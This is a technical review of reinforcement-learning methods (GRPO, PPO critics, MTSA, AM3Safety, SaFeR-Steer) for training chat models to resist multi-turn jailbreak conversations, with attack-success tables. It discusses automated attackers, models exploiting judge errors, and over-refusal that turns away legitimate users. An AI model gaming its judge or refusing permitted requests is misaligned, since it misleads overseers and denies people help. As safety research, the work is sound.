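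The penalty for consistently unsafe turns is also limited because GRPO learns from differences between rollouts. It can work only when a turn's safety scores are low but not identical. If all eight replies at a turn are equally unsafe, their safety scores cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group average, whatever weight the turn has. The extra weight then only magnifies differences in helpfulness, which reinforces the more helpful unsafe replies when none should be encouraged.

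Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the eight-turn conversations in SafeMT, a set of multi-turn safety conversations. The table gives their results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The win rates come from comparisons with the original model, so 50% means no change.

| Training | Attack success (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.92 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
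| SPA-VL | 30.90 | 33.47 | 45.15 |
| MM-DPO | 44.75 | 63.78 | 51.79 |
| AM3Safety, equal weights | 29.46 | 27.43 | 53.51 |
| AM3Safety, minimum safety score | 10.40 | 52.00 | 52.60 |
| AM3Safety, variance weights | 28.06 | 63.19 | 58.19 |

Compared with equal weights, variance weighting lowers attack success by only 1.4 points but more than doubles the helpfulness win rate. The minimum improves safety by far the most, cutting attack success to 10.40% while leaving helpfulness slightly above that of the original model. Zhu and colleagues prefer variance weights because they balance safety and helpfulness better. A developer who cares mainly about preventing harm could reasonably prefer the minimum based on the same results. Hu and colleagues also got an improvement from a reward that includes a minimum.

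On another model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, AM3Safety reduced attack success from 48.95% to 38.44%, and SPA-VL reduced it further, to 32.25%. But AM3Safety had a helpfulness win rate of 82.10%, compared with 48.36% for SPA-VL. Neither LLaVA nor Qwen lost general ability overall, and Qwen's score on ConvBench, a test of ordinary multi-turn conversation about images, rose from 52.36% to 59.97%.

The helpfulness result appears fragile. It depends on $\beta$, the weight given to helpfulness, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1. The helpfulness win rate was 20.80% with $\beta = 0$, as might be expected, but it was only 26.67% with $\beta = 1$ and 26.21% with $\beta = 10$. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on helpfulness disrupts the pattern of refusing and then explaining that the model learned at the start. Even so, it is strange that raising $\beta$ above 0.1 cut the win rate by more than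 half. Attack success stayed between 28% and 30% at all four values of $\beta$. Equal turn weights gave similar figures to the poor choices of $\beta$, so training may tend to end in one of two habits, curt refusal or refusal with an explanation, and small changes may decide which. Repeated training runs would show whether variance weighting reliably produces the better habit.

AM3Safety is also less of an MDP than its formulation suggests. According to Hu and colleagues, it runs GRPO on fixed dialogues, so the model's reply cannot change what the user asks next. Although the method scores whole conversations, it therefore cannot train a model to guide a conversation.

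### Errors and preferences of the judge

Both systems depend on automated judges, and combining many turn scores can magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of safe replies as unsafe, independently at each turn. A ten-turn conversation with no unsafe reply then gets at least one false mark with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The minimum would score every conversation with a false mark as a failure, while the mean would shift only slightly. The true error rate may be higher than 5%, since the automated judge in *SafeDialBench* agreed with human experts about 81–82% of the time, according to Cao. The mixture limits the effect of false marks, which is another reason to use it instead of the minimum alone.

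Errors that follow a pattern are harder to remove than random ones, because the model being trained learns to exploit them. In AM3Safety, InternVL3-78B scores the replies, but it also split the harmful questions into parts, played the user and filtered the conversations. A kind of harm that it fails to recognise could therefore be missing from both the data and the reward. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on one model and suggest that future versions might learn to score themselves, though it isn't clear that self-scoring would catch harms the model fails to recognise.

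SaFeR-Steer's judges base their safety scores partly on how a model refuses. The tutor gives 8 out of 10 for safety to a firm, neutral refusal, and 10 only if the student also offers a safe alternative and ends with a question that leads the user towards it. The separate test judge, GPT-5-nano, gives 0 to a bare refusal. An alternative is usually better for the user, and rewarding one is a sensible guard against models that refuse everything. But the student trained to refuse in the style that the test rewards, and the competing methods did not, so some of its lead in safety scores reflects that style rather than safer answers.

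The tutor's usefulness score does little to balance this, because it is determined by the safety score. A reply with a safety score of 4 or less gets 1 for usefulness, one with 6 or 8 gets 8, and one with 10 gets 10. The safety scale runs from full compliance with a harmful request to a perfect refusal. It doesn't cover good answers to harmless questions, even though the attack scripts are written to open with a harmless question. The score for a plain, helpful answer at turn one therefore depends on how the tutor interprets the scale. A tutor that applies it literally will teach the student to decline early.

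The helpfulness scores in the test results are only limited evidence that a model doesn't refuse too often. The test judge is instructed not to mark correct refusals as unhelpful, so a model can score well on risky conversations by refusing at the right moments. A cautious student model could score well there and still turn away a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist researching a crime. To detect this, the model must be tested on harmless conversations that resemble the early turns of an attack, with refusals counted as errors.

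AM3Safety's results show that good safety scores can hide excessive refusal. With equal turn weights, attack success fell by about 19 points and the harmlessness win rate rose, but Zhu and colleagues found that the model refused too often, and its helpfulness win rate was only 27.43%. The minimum rule gave by far the lowest attack success but a lower harmlessness win rate than variance weighting, 52.60% against 58.19%. This may be partly because the comparison ranks a plain refusal below one that gives reasons.

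## Why are critics over whole dialogues costly and unstable?

SaFeR-Steer gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage. A critic can assign credit more directly by predicting the remaining reward after each reply. A reply that lowers this prediction gets more blame than one that leaves it unchanged. But the critic has to learn these predictions from sparse and noisy outcomes while the policy keeps changing. When a prediction is wrong, training can reinforce the reply that caused the harm.

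### How a critic is fitted and used

A critic is usually a language model with a *value head*, a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. One way to fit it is to let the policy finish many conversations, then minimise the squared difference between $V(s_h)$, the predicted value at turn $h$, and the return that followed. *Temporal-difference learning* can update the critic before a conversation ends, because its target is the reward at this turn plus the critic's own prediction one turn later. This target is less noisy because it doesn't depend on everything that happens afterwards, but an error in the later prediction carries over to the earlier one.

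The gap between this target and the current prediction is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_h = r_h + \gamma V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h).$$

After the last turn, $V$ is zero. If the critic is accurate, the average of $\delta_h$ over the user's possible answers is exactly the advantage of the reply. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), the usual method in PPO, also adds the errors from later turns with shrinking weights:

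$$A_h = \delta_h + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{h+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{h+2} + \cdots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate depends on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the predictions for later turns cancel out, and the estimate is the observed return minus $V(s_h)$.

Some papers use "critic" more loosely. The "safety critic" in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) is a judge, a language model that finds violations in text the policy has already written. It was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples. A critic in the sense used here has to forecast the rest of a conversation, which is much harder.

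### One harmful ending and three critics

Suppose a three-turn conversation ends in harm, the only reward is −1 at the end, and $\gamma = 1$. An accurate critic gives the history a value of −0.2 at the start, −0.7 after the first reply and the user's answer, and −0.9 by the third turn. These values mean that the chance of a harmful ending was 20%, then 70%, then 90%. The table compares this critic with two faulty ones.

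| Critic | Predicted values | Advantages at λ = 0 | Advantages at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.2, −0.7, −0.9 | −0.5, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.8, −0.3, −0.1 |
| Always zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Wrong at turn two only | −0.2, 0, −0.9 | +0.2, −0.9, −0.1 | −0.8, −1.0, −0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the accurate critic assigns most of the penalty to the first reply. The critic that always outputs zero assigns all of it to the last reply, although the conversation was almost certain to end badly before that reply. The third critic is wrong about only one history, but that error makes training increase the probability of the first reply and assign nearly all of the penalty to the second.

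A higher $\lambda$ protects against this mistake. The error in the second value shifts the first reply's advantage by $0.7(1-\lambda)$, so the sign is wrong only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.22. But a higher $\lambda$ also makes the advantage estimate noisier. Of the conversations that reach the second history, 70% end in harm. At $\lambda = 1$, the first reply's advantage is −0.8 in those conversations and +0.2 in the rest. The average is −0.5, which is correct, but the algorithm needs many conversations to estimate it reliably.

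The user's messages add noise to the advantage estimate at every setting of $\lambda$. The −0.7 is the value of a history that includes the user's second message, so what the user wrote lowers the first reply's advantage. If a different user had thanked the model and left, the same reply would have had an advantage of +0.2.

### What a second model costs

In PPO, the critic is often as large as the policy and trains alongside it. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mixed-precision arithmetic, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A seven-billion-parameter critic therefore adds about 112 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process text. Gao and colleagues left PPO out of the REFUEL experiments for this reason.

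Developers can save memory by sharing or freezing parts of the critic. *ArCHer* trains two Q-value models and two value models, and uses the lower estimate from each pair because critics tend to overestimate. All four share one language model and differ only in their small output heads. Belaire and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the heads, which takes about six hours on two H100 processors for an eight-billion-parameter model. However, a frozen model may not represent all the information needed to forecast the conversation, and a small head can't add what is missing.

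Training time can be a bigger problem than memory. In one *ArCHer* experiment, an existing method that learns a value for every token took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the most successful attempts took less than one day.

### Predicting once per token or once per turn

*ArCHer* was an early attempt to avoid this by training the critic on whole utterances. The critic learns by temporal differences from one turn to the next, and its estimate of a reply's advantage serves as the reward for ordinary token-by-token training within that reply.

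The researchers tested this on word games, a text adventure and a simulated online shop, mostly with GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, and *ArCHer* needed fewer than 1,000. This hundredfold reduction comes partly from the turn-level critic and partly from reusing old conversations, which PPO discards after each update. The reuse also matters for stability, because training became unstable when the researchers kept only the 48 most recent attempts.

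*ArCHer* also includes a bound on the squared error of the estimated advantages. The bound is larger for a token-level critic than for an utterance-level critic by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With 64 tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is 7.6. Both bounds describe worst cases, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, suggest that one reason token-level critics struggle is that they must fit two kinds of step. Each step within a reply adds a single token that the model generated, while the step between replies adds a whole block of text from outside. The critic drifts towards an average of the two and predicts neither well. Turn-PPO instead makes one prediction per turn, which takes no extra computation because the same model still reads the same text.

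Predicting by turn also allows more freedom in choosing $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves 90% of a reward's weight after ten turns. The same discount per token leaves 0.004% after 1,000 tokens, so the early part of a conversation would hardly count. Li and colleagues therefore set both to 1 for the token-level version, and found that $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well for turns.

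They compared GRPO with both kinds of PPO on two tasks. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description and buys it. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, where some wrong moves can't be undone. The table gives average rewards.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, token-level critic | PPO, turn-level critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
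| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

These results favour a critic. GRPO crashed in three of the five settings, and neither version of PPO did. On WebShop, the researchers tried to prevent the crash by changing how GRPO normalises rewards, removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and using more varied questions. These changes at best delayed it. The researchers attribute the crash partly to GRPO giving every turn the same advantage, which a critic avoids.

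Predicting by turn raised the reward less consistently, by 19% and 29% on Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. The WebShop table gives no error ranges, so it is unclear whether a difference that small is real. PPO with reasoning avoided a crash but learned poorly, scoring far lower than the same model did without reasoning.

PPO needed careful tuning as well. The critic's learning rate had to be about five to ten times the policy's, and slight changes to either could make training fail. But PPO can cover more questions with the same number of rollouts. In one baseline setting, 32 rollouts covered 32 questions with PPO but only two with GRPO, which made 16 attempts at each. Generating rollouts takes most of the time in this kind of training, so a critic doesn't necessarily make it slower.

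### A collapse during search training

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, examine a failed PPO run in which a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a token-level critic was learning to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Between steps 250 and 300, the advantages became highly variable and the share of valid search calls collapsed. The policy's gradients then exploded, and its success rate fell sharply. The researchers note that when the only reward comes at the end, little constrains the critic's predictions for intermediate turns, and temporal-difference learning passes the errors in those predictions backwards.

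The critic was probably not the only cause. PPO often makes several updates from one batch of conversations. Because the policy changes between updates, PPO reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. These ratios were fluctuating widely for formatting tokens at steps 243 and 247, just before the collapse. The researchers stabilised training by using one ratio per turn and shrinking the updates that relied heavily on outdated data. Neither change alters how the critic estimates advantages. GRPO, which has no critic, was also unstable on the same kind of task and benefited from the second change. On medical questions, the stabilised GRPO averaged 55.3%, slightly better than the stabilised PPO's 53.9%.

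### Bad starting values and interrupted attempts

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the critic's role more clearly through phone-control experiments. A seven-billion-parameter model learned eight everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, on real Android systems running in the cloud. Each attempt lasted up to 32 steps, and a language model judged whether it succeeded.

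Returns in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, but a value head with random weights can output any number. If it predicts 3 for one state and −2 for the next, the temporal-difference error is −5, which is five times the maximum return in magnitude. With such a critic, the policy collapsed immediately. Training was especially sensitive to the critic because the researchers used $\lambda = 0.95$ for each token. After 100 tokens, the weight in the GAE formula falls to 0.6%, so the final reward affects earlier tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

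Training only the critic for the first 30 steps prevented the collapse. So did starting the critic with a prediction of 0.1 for every state, which let the policy begin learning at once and made training faster overall. Beechey and colleagues recommend using both measures in case the initial prediction is poor.

When a system crash or another outside event interrupted an attempt in one study, assuming that the attempt would have earned no further reward led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than using the critic's prediction for the last state, which is the correct method in theory. The assumption introduced an error, but the error was predictable and did less damage than the critic's unreliable predictions.

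### EasyPPO: two faults and three repairs

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of PPO's instability to two faults in how critics learn and argues that both can be fixed.

Developers often exclude answers cut off by the length limit from training because their scores are unreliable. This can make the critic overestimate a prompt's value. Suppose that half of the answers to a prompt are cut off and score 0, while the finished ones average 0.6. The prompt's true value is 0.3, but a critic trained only on finished answers learns to predict 0.6. A finished answer that scores 0.5 then has an advantage of −0.1 instead of +0.2, and the policy gets no credit for finishing. In a coding experiment, the average score of the finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Developers can fix this by excluding unfinished answers only from policy updates and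 still training the critic on them.

The other fault arises because returns vary more for some prompts than for others. Let $R$ be the return, $\phi(s)$ the features that the critic computes from the text, and $g$ the gradient for its final layer. On average, the squared size of the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2 \mid s\big] = \lVert\phi(s)\rVert^2\Big[\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)\Big].$$

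The first term in the brackets is the critic's error, which shrinks as the critic learns. The second is the variance of the returns, which the critic's learning cannot remove. As the critic improves, the prompts with the most variable returns increasingly dominate its updates, even if it predicts their average returns correctly. *EasyPPO* reduces this imbalance by dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns. It also splits each batch into four parts and limits the size of each part's gradient separately, so an extreme result distorts fewer of the others.

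Zhou and colleagues tested these changes with nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on programming, mathematics and multi-turn search. The table shows each method's best validation score out of 100. "Best alternative" means the highest-scoring method other than EasyPPO.

| Task | PPO | Best alternative | EasyPPO | Relative gain over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCS) | 12.90 | 13.91 | 14.82 | 14.89% |
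| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 64.06 | 64.06 (PPO) | 65.52 | 2.28% |
| Multi-turn search (Search-R1) | 39.48 | 42.33 | 43.22 | 9.47% |

The absolute gains over PPO range from 1.46 to 3.74 points, which is less impressive than the relative gains suggest. But the best score in a run may come just before a collapse, so the table leaves out much of the benefit. EasyPPO did not collapse on any task, while every competing method collapsed on at least one. These comparisons use one run per method and task. In another test, on programming, the researchers ran EasyPPO and the strongest competing method three times each from different initial critics. The competing method collapsed in two runs and EasyPPO in none.

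The fixes also depend on one another. When the batch was split into four parts without an adjustment for noisy returns, a temporary drop in performance became a lasting collapse.

*EasyPPO* is good evidence that these faults can be fixed, but it doesn't cover every problem with critics over whole dialogues. Only its search task has several turns, and all its experiments set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. With those settings, the critic's predictions for later states cancel out of the advantage. This prevents the error in the third row of the three-critic table, where one wrong value changed the first reply's advantage from negative to positive. The error can still occur when developers choose a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

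### What carries over to safety

All this evidence comes from games, shopping, search, programming, mathematics and phone control. The memory demands, the danger of random starting values and the mismatch between tokens and turns should apply to safety training too, because they don't depend on what the reward measures. Other findings may not apply, and some of the fixes could be harmful.

The advice on interrupted attempts is one example. In the phone tasks, where rewards are positive, assuming a future reward of zero is pessimistic. If the only reward in a safety dialogue is −1 for harm, the same assumption is as optimistic as it can be, and a conversation that reaches its turn limit just before the model causes harm would count as safe. Leaving such conversations out of training has the same weakness as leaving out unfinished answers, because nothing would discourage the model from letting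 risky conversations run until the cut-off.

Rare failures are a deeper problem because they give the critic few examples to learn from. Suppose 1% of conversations end in harm and earn −1, while the rest earn 0. A critic that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0100, and one that always outputs the correct average, −0.01, has an error of 0.0099. The loss is therefore nearly the same whether the critic has learned the average risk or nothing at all, and a critic that has learned nothing can assign the whole penalty to the last reply. To do much better, the critic must predict lower values for the few dangerous histories, but a batch of 512 conversations contains only about five that end in harm.

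*EasyPPO*'s correction for noisy returns could make this worse. If 1% of conversations fail and each opening prompt gets 16 conversations, 85% of the groups would contain no failure. Their returns have no measured variation, so the formula that *EasyPPO* proposes for such rewards gives them about twice the weight of a group with one failure. Over many similar groups, the critic would learn a failure rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the weights from the same rollouts can introduce bias, though they found that it worked well in practice on mathematics and search tasks, which had a far more even mix of success and failure. Limiting the influence of extreme results raises a similar concern, because the extreme result may matter most in safety training.

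The judge's errors also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 1% of conversations are harmful, about 85% of the flagged conversations are false alarms, and a critic trained on these labels learns mainly to predict the judge's mistakes. The judge in the phone experiments was about 90% accurate, which was enough for tasks the model already completed some of the time but would not be enough to find failures that occur in one conversation out of a hundred.

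A value also depends on how the user behaves. *ArCHer* can reuse old conversations because its simulated shop and quizmaster always behave the same way. If developers keep improving a simulated attacker, old conversations no longer reflect how it behaves. A critic trained on them may assign a high value to a history that the new attacker can exploit.

### A test in dialogue safety, with a frozen policy

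Belaire and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Their system trains critics on simulated conversations in which the user either makes a legitimate request or gradually escalates towards a harmful one. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses the critics only to choose among its outputs. At each turn, the model writes five guesses about what the user wants. A critic scores each guess by the expected return of acting on it, and the system picks one at random, favouring higher scores. The model then writes candidate replies from that guess, and a second critic helps choose among them in the same way.

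The table shows the effect on GPT-5.4-mini. The critics are built on a much older seven-billion-parameter model. Defence is the percentage of harmful conversations in which the model refuses to help. Completion is the percentage of legitimate requests that the model answers correctly and safely. CARES-18k contains medical requests, and WildJailbreak contains general ones.

| System | CARES-18k defence | CARES-18k completion | WildJailbreak defence | WildJailbreak completion |
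|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.9 | 99.0 | 48.3 | 98.0 |
| No critic, medium reasoning | 50.0 | 99.4 | 50.8 | 97.9 |
| Value critic | 58.1 | 96.0 | 61.3 | 98.5 |
| Robust critic | 75.5 | 96.2 | 71.3 | 98.5 |

The value critic improves defence by 12 to 13 points with little harm to honest users, so a small critic can evidently help a stronger model. It is less clear whether the gain comes from looking ahead, because no experiment tests a critic that predicts only the immediate reward. Part of the gain may come from making the model consider several possible intentions before it replies.

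The robust version is harder to interpret. It adds a measure of how much better each guess is than the worst of the five. The published formula subtracts 0.8 times this measure from 0.2 times the expected return. The two tend to rise together, so the formula as printed would usually rank guesses with a *lower* expected return higher. If the code follows it, the extra improvement doesn't come from choosing the guess with the highest expected return.

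Belaire and colleagues prove that their sampling method never lowers the critic's average score for the chosen guess, but safety improves only to the extent that the critic is right. Because the language model is frozen, a bad prediction can spoil a reply but can't change the policy's weights. The experiment avoids the feedback between critic and policy that caused the collapses in other tasks.

No published experiment appears to have used a critic over whole dialogues to train a chat model to be safe. Shani and colleagues trained dialogue policies with a critic, but for teaching and selling. Developers who train for safety over whole conversations have mostly avoided critics. *MTSA* avoids them on the grounds that they predict poorly. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) penalises a model for missing a warning sign or suggesting a treatment unsafe for the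 patient, but it uses GRPO to compare whole simulated interviews instead of training a critic.

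## Can the critic be left out, and what does that cost?

Developers can train on the outcomes of whole conversations without a critic that learns alongside the policy, and most who train for safety do. In exchange, they usually have to generate extra conversations and accept a rougher estimate of which reply caused the harm.

The literature describes four main substitutes for the critic. GRPO can compare several complete conversations and give every reply in a conversation the same advantage. REFUEL and *MTSA* continue a conversation from two alternative replies and compare the endings. Iterative Policy Optimization fits a Q-function to a batch of finished conversations, then holds it fixed and uses it as an ordinary reward model. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* adds a second bandit, which makes one choice for the whole conversation.

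| Substitute | What it estimates | What it must generate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group-relative score for all turns | How much better a conversation went than others with the same opening | A group of complete conversations, often eight | No update when all the scores are equal; harmless replies share the blame for harmful ones |
| Paired rollouts from a shared history | The difference between the Q-values of two replies | Two continuations to the end | A single pair is a noisy estimate |
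| Q-function fitted between batches | The Q-value of any reply | A batch of logged conversations, then single replies | Wrong about replies that seldom appear in the logs |
| Bandits at two time scales | The average outcome of each general setting for each kind of user | Complete conversations under each setting | Cannot change the setting partway through |

For a ten-turn conversation, a GRPO group of eight takes 80 replies from the model and about as many messages from a simulated user. Branching once at a random turn takes 15.5 replies on average, including the shared history. Iterative Policy Optimization needs ten replies for each logged conversation, then eight alternative replies to each history it trains on, but no user has to answer those alternatives.

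### One score for every turn

*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes multi-turn GRPO, in which every reply gets the reward of the whole conversation. This works poorly when failures are rare and the judge only passes or fails a conversation.

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ conversations in a group pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from the group is exactly

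$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average change to the model's parameters that would make the passing examples more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average for the failing ones. Their difference gives the direction of the update, and the size of the update depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores. Bay and Yearick consider single answers, but the same algebra applies to a conversation that gets one score.

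If every conversation in a group passes, or every one fails, $\sigma$ is zero and the group has no effect on the model. When each conversation fails with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. The table shows this probability for groups of eight.

| Failure rate | Groups with no effect | Conversations generated per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 66% | 24 |
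| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,004 |

The training signal therefore weakens as the model becomes safer. Once the failure rate drops below about 8%, most groups of eight have no effect. The same formula applies when successes are rare. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a case in which 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training, so the policy effectively stopped changing.

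One failure among eight conversations is enough for GRPO to produce an update. If all eight are safe, there is no update, and the developer has generated and scored them for nothing. Even when there is an update, it is based on very little evidence. At a 1% failure rate, 97% of the groups that produce an update contain exactly one failure. GRPO gives every reply in that conversation an advantage of −2.65, including the harmless ones, and gives the other conversations +0.38 each. The model therefore gets only one example of what to avoid. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses the opposite case, in which successes are rare, and finds that the updates are noisy for the same reason.

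The usual variants of GRPO are of limited help when failures are rare. DAPO discards groups whose scores are all equal and samples new ones. This keeps every training batch full, but at a 1% failure rate the developer still has to generate about 104 conversations for each useful group. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. For a group with one failure among eight, this makes the update a third as large, so rare failures have even less effect on training.

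Larger groups help but require more compute. According to Bay and Yearick, when one outcome occurs 5% of the time, a group of eight achieves on average 54% of the update that a very large group would give, and reaching 95% takes a group of 69. By the same formula, when the outcome occurs 1% of the time, a group of eight achieves only 26%, and reaching 95% would take a group of more than 250.

Using graded scores is a remedy that takes less compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends a reward that can take a range of values and advises developers to track the share of groups whose responses all get the same score, starting from the first training step. SaFeR-Steer's graded scores combine the lowest and the average turn score. One version of the paper by Hu and colleagues applies this mixture once to each finished conversation,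 which avoids the summed version's weaker penalty for late failures.

With graded scores, two safe conversations seldom tie, but the difference between them may have little to do with safety. Suppose seven conversations score 0.90 and one scores 0.88 because its refusal was slightly curt. GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the eighth conversation had scored far lower for causing serious harm. Hu and colleagues subtract the average without dividing, so a small difference in scores stays small.

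*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, which derives advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token so that training can continue even when all the scores in a group are equal. However, these updates contain no new information about which replies risk harm.

Assigning credit to individual turns requires a separate method. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains models for conversations with people who need care. It normalises the turn-level and conversation-level signals in separate groups before combining them, so a good reply in a bad conversation can keep some of its credit. It also enforces safety with a hard mask on the advantages, instead of subtracting from the reward a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh.

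### MTSA: comparing two endings

*MTSA*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, is the clearest use of paired rollouts for safety. The researchers trained two older seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-chat. In each of three rounds, they used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. An automated attacker pursued the harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns.

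The training data come from the turns at which the model gave a harmful reply. In the first round, when the model is still unsafe, the researchers rewrite those replies using a safety prompt. In later rounds, they sample several replies from the model and rely on it to produce safer alternatives. They continue the conversation to its end from each alternative and score the endings with a reward model that weighs safety against helpfulness. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring conversations form a training pair.

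Training then uses REFUEL's loss. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-probability of one reply minus the change for the other, and let $R$ and $R'$ be the rewards of the two endings. REFUEL minimises

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Delta - (R - R')\Big)^2.$$

*MTSA* prints the loss as $\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Delta - (R-R')^2$, with only the reward difference squared. The policy can't change the rewards of endings already collected, so minimising this expression would push $\Delta$ down without limit, even when the first reply was the safer one. The placement of the square is almost certainly a typo, because the paper's explanation matches REFUEL's version.

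REFUEL draws both replies from the current policy, while the first round of *MTSA* includes rewritten replies. This may be an advantage for *MTSA*. A model that almost never declines at a certain point can't learn the value of declining there from its own samples, and a rewrite supplies the missing example.

Keeping only the best and worst of several rollouts is harder to defend, because it exaggerates the difference in reward. REFUEL's reward difference is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values because it comes from two independent rollouts. If three rollouts vary purely by chance and their rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on average, even though the replies are equally good. The errors don't consistently favor either reply in that case, but they add noise, which is already the method's main weakness.

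#### Results

The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. HARM and MART are earlier methods that also alternate between finding attacks and training against them. CoSafe tests safety over several turns, and BeaverTails tests it on single questions. The first three columns give the percentage of unsafe results. MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10.

| Training | MTSA's attacker | CoSafe | BeaverTails | MT-Bench |
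|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 41.20 | 24.5 | 6.76 |
| HARM, three rounds | 52.5 | 26.75 | 17.5 | 6.35 |
| MART, three rounds | 48.5 | 26.78 | 15.5 | 6.46 |
| MTSA, one round | 42.5 | 27.58 | 16.5 | 6.72 |
| MTSA, three rounds | 23.5 | 18.78 | 11.5 | 6.78 |

Attack success fell by 51 points with no loss in general conversation. For Llama-2, it fell from 50.5% to 24.0%, while the MT-Bench score dropped only slightly, from 5.64 to 5.57. Training also protected against attacks it had not included. The success rates of two other published multi-turn attacks on Zephyr fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. These are relative reductions of 71% and 66%, close to the 68% for *MTSA*'s own attacker, so the model did not simply memorise that attacker's behaviour.

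There are two reasons to be cautious about the 23.5% attack success rate. First, an attack counts as successful only if GPT-4o gives the reply the maximum harm score of 5. A reply that contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the user wanted scores 4 and counts as a successful defence, so the true rate of unsafe replies is probably higher. Second, the test goals come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that also supplied some of the training goals.

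#### What caused the improvement

*MTSA* attributes much of its success to rewarding future outcomes, but its main comparison, with MART and HARM, can't establish this because the training data differs as well as the objective. MART trains on single-prompt attacks, and HARM generates its test conversations differently. In SaFeR-Steer, training on conversations instead of single questions added almost 20 points without any reinforcement learning.

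The researchers also compared their loss with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and IPO (a relative of DPO), and found that theirs had higher win rates for safety and helpfulness. This comparison is more informative, but it tests the form of the loss as well as the horizon. They did not train a version on the same pairs of replies with a reward for only the immediate reply, so the results show that the whole system works but not how much the rollouts contribute.

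The timing of the gains suggests that other components matter too. Attack success fell by 32 points in the first round, the only round that used a safety prompt for the rewrites. That drop was 63% of the total improvement, but the first round of training often helps the most, so this doesn't prove that the rewrites were responsible.

#### Over-refusal

The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. The text of *MTSA* reports that the rate of false refusals rose by 5.62%, which it describes as acceptable. But the models improved on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, where lower scores are better. Zephyr's score fell from 0.283 to 0.231, and Llama-2's fell from 0.340 to 0.252.

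The figures may come from different tests, since the paper also mentions its own harmless test set. Even if the XSTest result is the right one, it covers only single prompts and leaves out honest conversations that resemble an attack.

#### What the extra rollouts cost

*MTSA* compares its method's token use with that of training only on the last turn, which used 1,792 tokens. Its method used 1,176 tokens for training and 982 for generating rollouts, or 2,158 in total. That is 366 tokens (20.4%) more. The paper reports 16.96% because it divides the difference by the new total instead of the baseline.

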